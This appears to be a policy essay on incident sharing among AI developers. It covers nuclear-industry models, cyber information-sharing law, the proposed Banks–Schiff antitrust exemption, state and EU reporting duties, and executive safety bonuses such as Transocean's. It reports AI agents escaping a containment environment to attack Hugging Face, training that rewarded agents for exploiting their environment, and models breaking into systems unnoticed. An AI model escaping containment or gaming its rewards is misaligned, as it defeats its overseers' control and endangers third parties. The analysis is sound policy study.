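After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested that oil companies create their own version of INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission noted that in both industries the worst company could ruin the reputation of all the others, no company could operate without the government's permission, and the companies knew more about their own technology than any regulator could.

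AI developers know more than their regulators, but they don't need an operating licence. The NRC could keep Peach Bottom closed until the company satisfied it, while no US agency licenses frontier models. If an AI version of INPO gave a developer a rating of 5, the developer could ignore it and release its next model on schedule. Amodei has proposed a power to block training or releases, which would come closest to the NRC's. Davis-Besse shows that a regulator may hesitate to use such a power when a shutdown is expensive.

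Sharing can be worthwhile even for a selfish company if an accident at one developer would also hurt the others. In the repeated game, suppose a serious accident at one developer would cost the other 100, and that hearing about the other's incident makes a developer 3 percentage points less likely to have such an accident. A developer that shares loses 6 but expects to save 3, so its net loss, k, is 3. Sharing then lasts if about one in 21 hidden incidents comes to light, compared with one in six before. If the warning reduced the chance of an accident by more than 6 percentage points, the developer would gain by sharing even if the other shared nothing in return.

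Three Mile Island halted the development of nuclear power in the US, so utilities had good reason to think this way. AI developers have less reason so far, since they seem to have lost few customers over the break-ins of 2026. A far more serious accident might lead governments to restrict every developer. Executives who expect that should already want to warn their rivals, but an INPO for AI would also have to include executives who don't expect it.

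Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them were monopolies in their own areas, so a company lost no customers by helping another fix its valves. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that oil companies worry more than regulated utilities about antitrust law and would fear exposing proprietary information. Both worries apply to AI developers. INPO has survived even though some US reactors now sell electricity in competitive markets, but those reactors all sell the same product, whereas a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training runs would learn how to build a better one.

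Developers could avoid that by having independent evaluators do the inspections. The Frontier Model Forum already brings together most of the companies whose chief executives would need to attend the meeting. The companies would have to let someone else decide what their rivals hear about them, as the utilities did.

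## Legal protection and legal duties for sharing

Oil companies and AI developers worry that exchanging information with rivals could break competition law. US companies that exchange information about cyber attacks have faced less legal risk since December 2015, when Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Lawmakers first consulted companies and others about the protection they would need, according to *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

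The law covers "cyber threat indicators" (details that help identify an attack, such as the flaw an intruder used) and "defensive measures" (ways to stop an attack). Sharing is voluntary, but a company that shares must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

Suppose a bank finds new malware and sends the details to a rival bank and the government. Nobody can sue the bank for sending them, and the exchange with its rival doesn't break antitrust law. A journalist can't get the details through a freedom of information request, and regulators face limits on using them against the bank. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists these protections. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the bank doesn't lose legal privilege, its right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential. But customers can still sue if the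 bank's poor security let the malware in, because the law protects only the sharing.

This law probably already covers some of the information about an AI break-in. The flaws that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face, and the traces they left, would fit the definition of an indicator fairly well. OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment probably wouldn't fit, although another developer could learn more from that finding than from the flaws and traces.

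### The government's automated exchange

The Department of Homeland Security runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which participants' computers exchange indicators automatically. About 300 organisations took part in 2020. In a 2024 report, the department's inspector general found that fewer than half as many took part in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent over those two years.

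The legal protections were the same in both years, so they don't explain the fall in volume. According to the inspector general, the volume fell largely because one federal agency stopped contributing, over security concerns about moving its data into the system. The department also had no proper plan for recruiting and keeping contributors. The high point may have been exaggerated too, since officials had claimed a rise of more than 160 per cent by 2020 but couldn't confirm the figure when the inspector general's staff asked.

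The exchange's figures show that legal protection wasn't enough to keep companies using a service they didn't find useful. They can't show how much sharing the law caused, because companies also share a lot of information through industry groups, such as the one for hospitals and other health organisations, and the figures leave most of it out.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

The 2015 law expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, which gave a rough test of what companies do without it. *CNAS (2026)*, a report from a Washington think tank, found that sharing slowed but didn't collapse. The security chief of the health sector's sharing group reported that companies were less willing to give the government important information. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said its members were involving lawyers more before they shared.

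These witnesses speak for industries that want the law renewed, and CNAS's account of the slowdown doesn't say how much information was shared. The lapse also began on the same day as a six-week government shutdown, which may explain why federal agencies sent back less information. But a shutdown wouldn't make private companies consult their lawyers, so the evidence that they did is more convincing.

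Congress has since renewed the law for short periods. A stopgap extended it to 30 January 2026, according to an older version of the Congressional Research Service briefing. On 3 February, President Trump signed another extension to 30 September, which also covered the period since the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

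In early December the law was still in force but due to expire within days. The House of Representatives has passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend it through 2035. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A company deciding whether to build a sharing system that will take two years to produce benefits would want to know whether the protection will last that long.

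### Why a legal shield doesn't stop free-riding

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled companies deciding how much to spend on computer security. Without sharing, a company spends until another dollar would prevent only a dollar's worth of losses. When companies share, each benefits from what the others have learned, so each spends less. Security can still improve if the shared knowledge is worth more than the spending it replaces. At the very least, a company can get the same security for less money.

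Companies benefit from sharing information with each other, but each does even better if it receives information and gives none. If every company tries this, nobody shares, and they all spend too little on security because none of them considers the benefit to the others. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing needs some incentive beyond the information itself.

A legal shield lowers the cost of sharing incident data but doesn't give a company a reason to share. If telling a rival about an incident costs a company $6 million, and $5 million of that is legal risk, a perfect shield leaves a cost of $1 million. A company that will hear about its rivals' incidents anyway still saves $1 million by saying nothing. But a fairly small reward or penalty would then be enough to get it to share. Similarly, in the repeated game, when sharing costs less, it can continue even if withholding is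 harder to detect.

The government's exchange had this problem in its early years, when only a handful of organisations outside the federal government sent indicators and many more received them. The model also suggests that an AI developer that can count on hearing about its rivals' incidents might spend less on looking for its own.

### What the Banks–Schiff exemption would allow

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies modelled on the 2015 law. Schiff's office argued that developers are the first to notice attacks on their models but hesitate to work with competitors because the law is unclear. The office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) points out that companies have legal protection when they share information about cyber threats but no equivalent for AI threats.

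The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would cover information about the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with serious consequences
- substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down the AI itself
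- improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of one of these harms
- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
- suffer unauthorised access, including distillation, that could lead to one of these harms or benefits one of those countries

The Hugging Face attack would fit, because OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. Amazon's Kiro outage probably wouldn't, for much the same reason it seems to fall outside the Forum's agreement.

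A developer could share with almost anyone outside the federal government. The amendment uses the 2015 law's definition of a "non-Federal entity", which includes private organisations and state and local governments but not foreign powers. Cursor could therefore receive a warning even though it isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, and so could an independent evaluator such as METR.

The companies would have to act in good faith, and no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve any other purpose. A company that receives information would need internal controls that, for example, stop its sales staff from using a rival's incident report. Exchanging prices or costs would remain illegal. A company that was sued would have to prove that it met the conditions, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an exchange that was a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

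The exemption would give much less protection than the 2015 law:

| Risk for a company that shares | 2015 cyber law | Banks–Schiff amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust claims | Protected | Protected if the company proves good faith and a security purpose |
| Other lawsuits over the sharing | Protected | No protection |
| Freedom of information requests | Protected | Protects only notices to the Attorney General |
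| Regulators using the information | Restricted | Restricts only the use of those notices |
| Loss of legal privilege | Protected | No protection |

McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, thinks companies avoid recording incidents mainly because injured people might use the records in court. The amendment wouldn't prevent that. A developer whose agent had hurt someone could describe the accident to a competitor without an antitrust risk, but the victim's lawyers might still obtain the description.

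The amendment would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they did so only to reduce one of the listed risks. They would have to send the Attorney General written notice beforehand, describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but wouldn't have to wait for approval. The amendment's explicit rule against price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts refers only to exchanges of information, not to these agreed delays. The drafters may have thought that requiring an exclusive safety purpose was enough, but the gap is odd because this is the part of the proposal that worries critics most.

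### Where the exemption stood in December 2026

By early December the exemption hadn't become law, and Congress hadn't yet published the final defence bill that might contain it.

By then, members of Congress had introduced the proposal both as an amendment to defence legislation and as a stand-alone bill. In the House, Representative Latta offered nearly the same wording as an amendment to that chamber's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On 13 July, Banks and Schiff filed their amendment in the Senate, where it was left for possible later consideration. The next day, the Senate voted 50–46 on whether to begin debating the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Debate still hadn't begun when MeriTalk reported on the business associations' November letter. On 23 July, Schiff and Banks also introduced a stand-alone bill in the Senate, and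 House members introduced a matching one. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker listed one Republican co-sponsor in the Senate (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026) and five Republicans and four Democrats in the House.

Press accounts from September disagree about what happened in between. Bloomberg, as relayed by Asianet Newsable, cited one unnamed person who said that negotiators had added the exemption to the defence bill. Two days after the briefing Bloomberg covered, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had "secured" it earlier in the year, though her headline uses the more cautious "sought". Both accounts could be accurate if the exemption was in a working draft, since the full Senate hadn't debated the bill, but it could still be dropped from the final text.

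In early December, people familiar with the negotiations expected the defence bill's final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The article covers three chip-export measures that congressional leaders had approved for inclusion, and doesn't mention the antitrust exemption. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a provision in the final text would have a good chance of becoming law. If negotiators leave the exemption out, the stand-alone bills will expire with this Congress in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

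### Do AI developers need an antitrust waiver?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the federal government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry works on voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that competition shortens the time companies have to build safeguards, and that companies that can't act together against distillation lose control of their most dangerous capabilities sooner. The article argues that a firmer legal basis for cooperation would help with both problems.

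A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its damages, so a company's general counsel might reasonably advise against discussing safety incidents with a competitor, even if the discussion is probably legal. The company would have to pay for a lawsuit itself, although the discussion may mostly benefit the competitor.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, doesn't think the company needs an antitrust waiver for its current talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because the talks Lehane described seem to concern safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow down. A developer that explains to a rival why its test environment leaked doesn't reduce customers' choice of products, as three developers would if they agreed to hold back their next models for six months. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission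 said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, a year before Congress exempted it from antitrust law.

The past two years also suggest that antitrust law isn't the main obstacle to incident sharing. The Forum's members have exchanged warnings since 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Google didn't cite competition law when it explained why it kept its three break-ins from the public. A developer can largely avoid the antitrust problem by publishing what it learned, as Anthropic did in July.

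Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the biggest AI developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, which relays reporting by The Hill. Bolt (2026) warns in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that regulation could entrench Big Tech's dominance. By October, these developers had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

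The fear of a cartel is reasonable when companies agree to delay releases. Suppose the market leaders agree that nobody should release a certain kind of model yet. Each company avoids the cost of racing the others, customers have to keep buying the existing products, and the companies' own researchers supply most of the evidence that the delay is necessary. The Attorney General would get a notice, but few officials could judge whether the danger was real.

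That objection is much weaker against exchanging incident reports. Congress could pass the information-sharing part of the Banks–Schiff proposal and leave agreed delays to a separate bill, perhaps one that requires government approval in advance. Members of a closed exchange would still have an advantage over outsiders, so Congress could also require them to offer safety lessons to any developer on the same terms.

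Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the idea of a waiver on different grounds. He told a House committee that AI developers shouldn't get "a blank check on liability", because the best way to guarantee safety is to hold them responsible for what they build. This confuses an antitrust waiver with a liability shield. An antitrust waiver for safety conversations wouldn't stop an injured person from suing a developer. But Bessent's suspicion has some basis, because OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

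### What developers must report to governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which follows much of California's wording, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports.

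| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Do the lessons reach rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Only through an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
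| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only through the office's yearly reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cyber security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No routine route |
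| Great American AI Act (US draft, June 2026) | Critical incidents at the largest developers | Not final | Federal regulators | $1 million a day | Not final |
| Secure AI Development Act (US Senate bill) | Safety incidents a developer chooses to report | None, because reporting is voluntary | A new federal reporting system | None for staying silent | Not final |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the US draft. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes its penalties and twice-yearly outside audits. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft also covered research funding and teacher training, and would have extended the 2015 cyber law through fiscal 2035.

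Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the incident-reporting duty went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said that the federal package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

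Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her new version would require more incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Politico, as cited in Lau and colleagues' November roundup. With Democrats taking over both chambers in January, she has little reason to accept a weaker bill now. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory incident reporting, so the idea has some support outside AI safety organisations.

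Democratic Senator Mark Warner's bill would combine a voluntary reporting system with a framework for testing models before release, according to Lau and colleagues' July roundup. The reporting system could become similar to NASA's system for pilots, but only if Congress gives people who report incidents protection comparable to the FAA's waiver.

### How the break-ins of 2026 would fit these laws

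California's reporting triggers would probably miss most of the year's known break-ins, because nobody was killed or injured. Catastrophic harm means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and none of the cases came close. The trigger most likely to cover the Hugging Face attack applies when a model deceives its own developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It doesn't apply during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, which isn't quite the same as a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies.

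Europe's list is more suitable because it includes serious cyber security breaches, with a reporting deadline of five days after the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI would have met this deadline for Hugging Face if it had told the AI Office when it told the public. It would have missed it by more than three weeks if it had waited as long as it did to tell the Australian government in the Medicare case. But the Act regulates models placed on the European market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so even this duty might not have applied fully.

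A shorter deadline wouldn't help when an incident falls outside the legal definition of what must be reported. New York gives developers 72 hours to report and California gives them 15 days, but neither deadline applies if a developer decides it hasn't had a critical safety incident. Developers can also miss incidents, as Anthropic did when its models broke into systems in April and it didn't notice until July. A duty to report doesn't help in that situation unless the law also requires developers to look for incidents. California lets members of the public report incidents, so employees and victims can report one that the developer hasn't.

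### Does telling the government help developers tell each other?

A legal duty to report incidents could make it easier for developers to share them with each other. A developer that must report an incident has to investigate it and write an account anyway, so sending a version to other developers takes little extra work. It also can't keep the incident completely secret. For decades, US nuclear operators have reported events to their regulator by law, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has privately passed the lessons to other plants.

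AI developers would have a stronger reason than nuclear operators to report incidents only to the government. The NRC publishes the reports it gets from nuclear operators, so a utility gives away less by discussing an event with its peers. California exempts AI incident reports from public records requests. The exemption probably makes developers more candid with officials, but a developer that then tells a rival about the incident would be revealing information that is still secret.

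A duty to report can also make lawyers more cautious. Suppose an engineer at one developer writes to a friend at another on 1 March that an agent has "escaped". The company's lawyers decide on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident and report it the next day. A regulator could treat the engineer's message as evidence that the company discovered the incident on 1 March and missed the deadline. After one case like that, lawyers would want to read every such message before it was sent. The Forum has warned that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The 2025 lapse of the cyber law makes this more plausible, because legal doubt did lead companies to involve their lawyers. But this evidence is indirect, since those companies were losing a protection rather than gaining a duty.

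The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for a 72-hour reporting duty, but bars anyone from using the report, or documents a company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. Investigators and plaintiffs can still pursue the underlying facts. An AI law could give the same protection to a message that warns another developer, and provide that the message alone doesn't start the reporting period. A developer would still have to answer for the incident, as Bessent wants, but warning others wouldn't leave it worse off.

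Governments could also pass on lessons from incidents. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. Bessent says the Treasury has used it to pass lessons from banks to other industries. A similar body for AI incidents could act as a trusted intermediary.

Legal rules for sharing incident data would have to work quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face helped uncover other developers' break-ins within days. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in California, its rivals could have expected to read about it in January 2027 at the earliest, in a summary without names.

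## Executive pay tied to safety and sustainability targets

A legal duty to report incidents falls on the company, but its executives decide how hard to look for them and how much to admit. A board can try to influence those decisions through executive pay. Many large companies already tie part of that pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as those for safety, pollution or diversity.

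In *ESG Overperformance*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) examined the pay disclosures that S&P 500 companies made for their 2023 shareholder meetings and found that 315 companies, or 63 per cent, used at least one ESG target in executive pay. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) put the share at 12 per cent in 2004 and 37 per cent in 2013.

### How a safety bonus works

The chief executive of a large US company usually gets a salary, a yearly cash bonus and a larger award of shares or options that pays out over several years. ESG targets mostly affect the cash bonus. A committee of independent directors chooses the measure, such as injuries per 200,000 hours worked, and its weight, meaning the part of the bonus that depends on it. The committee also sets a target, usually with a minimum score below which the executive gets nothing and a maximum that caps the payout. The part of the bonus that depends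 on the measure is then

payout = salary × target bonus as a share of salary × weight × score.

Badawi and Bartlett give the example of an executive with a salary of $1 million and a target bonus of $2 million. ESG targets have a weight of 20 per cent, so $400,000 of the bonus depends on them, split equally between an emissions target and a diversity target. The executive exactly meets the emissions target, scoring 1, and beats the diversity target by half, scoring 1.5. The average score is 1.25, so the ESG payout is $500,000. An executive who scored zero on emissions would still get $300,000, because the diversity score would make up for part of the miss.

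Directors can often override a score they consider unfair, or skip the formula and rate the executive's year as a whole. Shareholders may not learn what the target was, since US rules let a company withhold it if publication would help competitors. The chip company AMD gave that reason in 2023 for not revealing its "strategic milestones", but told shareholders that its directors had considered them challenging.

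### Transocean's bonuses for the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean, and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history. A year later, Transocean told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, and its executives received about two-thirds of their target bonus for safety.

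Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended filing on executive pay, shows how the company arrived at that figure. Safety had a weight of 25 per cent, split equally between two measures. One was the rate of recordable injuries, meaning work injuries or illnesses that needed more than minor first aid. The other was a severity score that Transocean had developed. The rig manager gave each incident a value based on how bad it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The company reviewed these values, added them up and adjusted the total for hours worked.

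The injury rate was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73, and scored 95.2 per cent under the formula. The severity score was 35.4, better than the target of 38, and earned 134.8 per cent. Together they would have paid 115 per cent of the target safety bonus. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths. The directors agreed, but kept the half of the bonus based on severity.

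| Measure | Weight in the bonus | Score | Share of target bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 95.2%, cut to 0 | 0 |
| Severity score | 12.5% | 134.8% | 16.8% |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | 187% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.8% |

(The filing gives the software score as 173 per cent, but the results it lists for training, timing and reliability come to 187 per cent, which also matches the total.)

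Newman's target bonus equalled his salary of $900,000. For a full year at that salary, 44.8 per cent of the target is about $403,000, with $252,000 for the software and $151,000 for safety.

### Why nine deaths barely moved the score

The injury rate gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 per 200,000 hours means about 150 recordable injuries and illnesses. Nine deaths are 6 per cent of those. Nine deaths at 30 points each would make up 270 of the 7,133 points in the severity score, or just under 4 per cent. A heavy tool that fell and hit nobody could also score 30.

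If the directors hadn't intervened, the nine deaths would have cost an executive on Newman's target roughly $30,000 to $50,000 in safety bonus, depending on whether each death counted separately in the severity score. Executives also lost money because cash flow was far below target, which wiped out half the bonus, and because the company's shares fell from about $83 in February to an average of about $64 in the weeks before the end of October. So the accident probably reduced their pay much more through the financial measures than through the safety ones. But financial measures reduce pay only after an accident has happened, and only if it is large enough to show up in the accounts.

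Both safety measures also missed the kind of danger that destroyed the rig. Slips, falls and dropped tools are common enough to count, but blowouts are rare, and a crew can go years without an injury while the equipment meant to prevent a blowout deteriorates. Engineers call the prevention of such disasters process safety. The chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, said its past investigations had found companies watching injury rates while "virtually overlooking looming process safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. The board's final report on the disaster, CSB (2016), criticised Transocean's bonuses for focusing too little on process safety.

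Transocean's own figures show how little the injury rate revealed about deaths:

| | Injury rate | Severity score | Deaths | What the directors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 | Paid nothing for safety |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | Paid executives no bonus at all |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | Paid for severity but not for the injury rate |

The injury rate improved every year while deaths rose. Deaths are rare enough to vary a lot by chance, and all nine in 2010 happened in one accident, so the table doesn't show that Transocean's rigs were becoming steadily more dangerous. But it does show that directors can't be relied on to correct a bad formula consistently. They cancelled the safety bonus after two deaths and the whole bonus after four, but paid part of the safety bonus after nine.

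### How the public and the regulator reacted

Transocean soon said it regretted its "insensitive" wording, according to a Dow Jones report carried by gCaptain. Five executives then promised to donate their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families, Offshore (2011) reported. *Transocean's safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011) put their bonuses at $898,282, so they kept most of the money.

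In June 2011 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2011), asked the company why its directors had cancelled the safety bonus in earlier years but left the severity part in place after Deepwater Horizon. It also asked for the rig's own severity score. Transocean (2011) replied to a further letter in August by proposing to amend its disclosure. In November the SEC (2011) still wanted the number of deaths in each year and a comparison of Deepwater Horizon with the other rigs.

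The amended filing of 25 November includes the deaths. It gives the range of severity scores across the fleet, from zero to 677.7, but doesn't identify the rig with the highest score, and it still doesn't explain why the directors tied the bonus to severity. The regulator's questions made the bonus much easier for outsiders to understand but came too late to change it, and Transocean kept the weight of safety at 25 per cent for 2011.

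### How rarely executives miss ESG targets

Transocean might just have been unlucky in its choice of measures. Badawi and Bartlett looked for a wider pattern by comparing how often companies missed the ESG and financial targets for executives' yearly bonuses. Companies reported both kinds of result themselves, though auditors check most of the financial figures.

| | ESG targets | Financial targets |
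|---|---|---|
| Companies with results they could classify | 247 | 479 |
| Missed every target | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |
| Met or beat every target | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |

The number of targets can't easily explain the gap. A company with many ESG targets is less likely to miss all of them, but it is also less likely to meet all of them. Yet companies met all their ESG targets far more often than they met all their financial targets.

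These companies may have performed very well, in which case their ESG ratings should have improved. Badawi and Bartlett compared scores from three rating agencies before and after the bonuses. The scores of companies that met all their targets generally improved no more than those of other companies, although one agency's scores showed a small advantage in one of two comparisons. This doesn't rule out strong performance, because the ratings rely partly on companies' own disclosures and may be poor measures of real performance.

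The other possibility is that executives persuade directors to set easy targets. Shareholders get an advisory vote on executive pay, and companies where the vote against was 10 percentage points higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to have met all their ESG targets. The vote had no such link with meeting all the financial targets. Shareholders may have objected to something else in the pay plan, but the difference fits the idea that they recognized the ESG targets were too easy.

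Executives missed safety targets more than any other kind of ESG target. Of the 59 companies that missed an ESG target, 30 missed one for safety, usually for the injury rate that federal law requires them to record. EOG Resources, an oil and gas company, met its targets for methane, flaring and spills that year but missed its injury target. Badawi and Bartlett think a standard measure makes it harder to set an easy target, because shareholders can compare the target with earlier years. But safety targets are also most common in dangerous industries, which might miss them more often simply because the work is dangerous.

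Atanasov, Black and Boutchkova found that oil and gas executives were more likely to achieve financial targets that outsiders couldn't easily check. Executives also landed on or just above such targets suspiciously often, compared with just below. That pattern disappeared at companies with better whistleblower programmes, perhaps because an employee who knows the real figure can report a false one.

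### Small amounts and unclear goals

Even an honest target may not matter much to the executive it is meant to influence. In Badawi and Bartlett's sample, ESG targets determined an average of 15 per cent of the yearly bonus, which made up about 18 per cent of a chief executive's target pay. About 2.5 per cent of target pay therefore depended on ESG results. At the 48 companies that included ESG targets in their long-term share awards, the figure was nearly 7 per cent.

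Newman's safety bonus at Transocean was $225,000 at target, or about 3 per cent of his total pay. It was large relative to the yearly plan, but he also had a long-term award with a target value of $5.4 million. An executive choosing between a safety repair and a higher share price would have had a clear financial reason to prefer the share price. This is the same multitask problem as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

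In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that such pay can work as companies now design it. They studied 97 of the largest US companies, of which 52.6 per cent used ESG measures in their chief executives' pay in 2020, according to Conversable Economist's *Qualms about Linking Executive Pay to Social Goals* (2023). Almost none disclosed enough for an outsider to judge whether the executive had earned the money. Bebchuk and Tallarita object that the measures cover only some of the people a company affects, and only some of what matters to them. Transocean's bonus is an extreme example, because neither safety measure counted the oil that reached the Gulf of Mexico.

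Research by Efing and colleagues suggests that how strongly companies tie executive pay to ESG measures depends on the industry. Large companies, especially banks and other financial firms, often list many ESG measures but leave most of them to directors' judgement and give them little weight, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle* (2024). Energy companies, utilities and manufacturers more often use binding measures with larger weights. In those industries, cutting emissions or waste can also save money or avoid fines. Boards therefore seem to use strong incentives mostly where executives already had financial reasons to act, which makes it hard to tell how much difference the bonus makes.

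### Evidence that these bonuses can work

Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied 4,395 public companies in 21 countries between 2011 and 2020. They found that emissions fell after companies linked pay to climate goals, according to *Feet to the Fire*, a summary in a Stanford research series. They found no effect on operating performance or share price. A fall in emissions is better evidence than a met target, because directors can't produce it by choosing an easy target. But a company that already plans to close a coal plant may add a climate bonus at the same time, and its emissions would have fallen without it.

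*Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, 2024) compares explicit targets with implicit ones, where the link to pay is looser. Companies with explicit targets did better on outcomes they could measure precisely, such as emissions, while implicit targets didn't help. For goals that are harder to measure, such as involvement in the local community, implicit targets did help, and sometimes worked better than explicit ones. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

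Badawi and Bartlett also found some evidence in favor of ESG pay. At two of the three rating agencies, companies with ESG targets in their annual bonuses had slightly higher 2023 ratings, by about two points, than other companies in the same industry with the same earlier score. The third agency's ratings showed no difference. Meeting every target generally wasn't associated with better ratings. Boards that adopt targets may also be the ones that care about ESG, and they would probably have pushed for improvements without the bonus.

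Badawi and Bartlett note that a study by Flammer, Hong and Minor links such pay to better financial performance. This finding is useful to shareholders who worry about the cost, but a more profitable company isn't necessarily safer.

Pay probably changes behaviour when it depends on something a company can measure well and can't easily fake. Emissions from a power station come fairly close to that. Safety incidents are harder, because the company often learns of them only when an employee decides to report one.

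### When a bonus makes injuries disappear from the records

Injury rates are calculated per 200,000 hours, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. Suppose a factory of that size has five recordable injuries a year, and its manager gets a bonus for four or fewer. The manager could prevent an injury by installing a guard on a machine, but it would be cheaper to persuade one worker to accept a bandage instead of seeing a doctor, so that the injury counts as first aid and isn't recorded. Either would cut the published rate by 20 per cent.

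GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examines a closely related problem, rewards for workers. It distinguishes rate-based programmes, which reward a low number of reported injuries, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. GAO estimated that 22 per cent of US manufacturers had rate-based programmes and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012). Only 25 per cent had any programme, so some must have had both.

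Rewards for low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries, as may drug tests after an accident, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*. A prize for the whole team could add to the pressure, because when one worker reports a sprained wrist, everyone else loses the prize too. GAO also found that managers who encourage open communication may get more reports.

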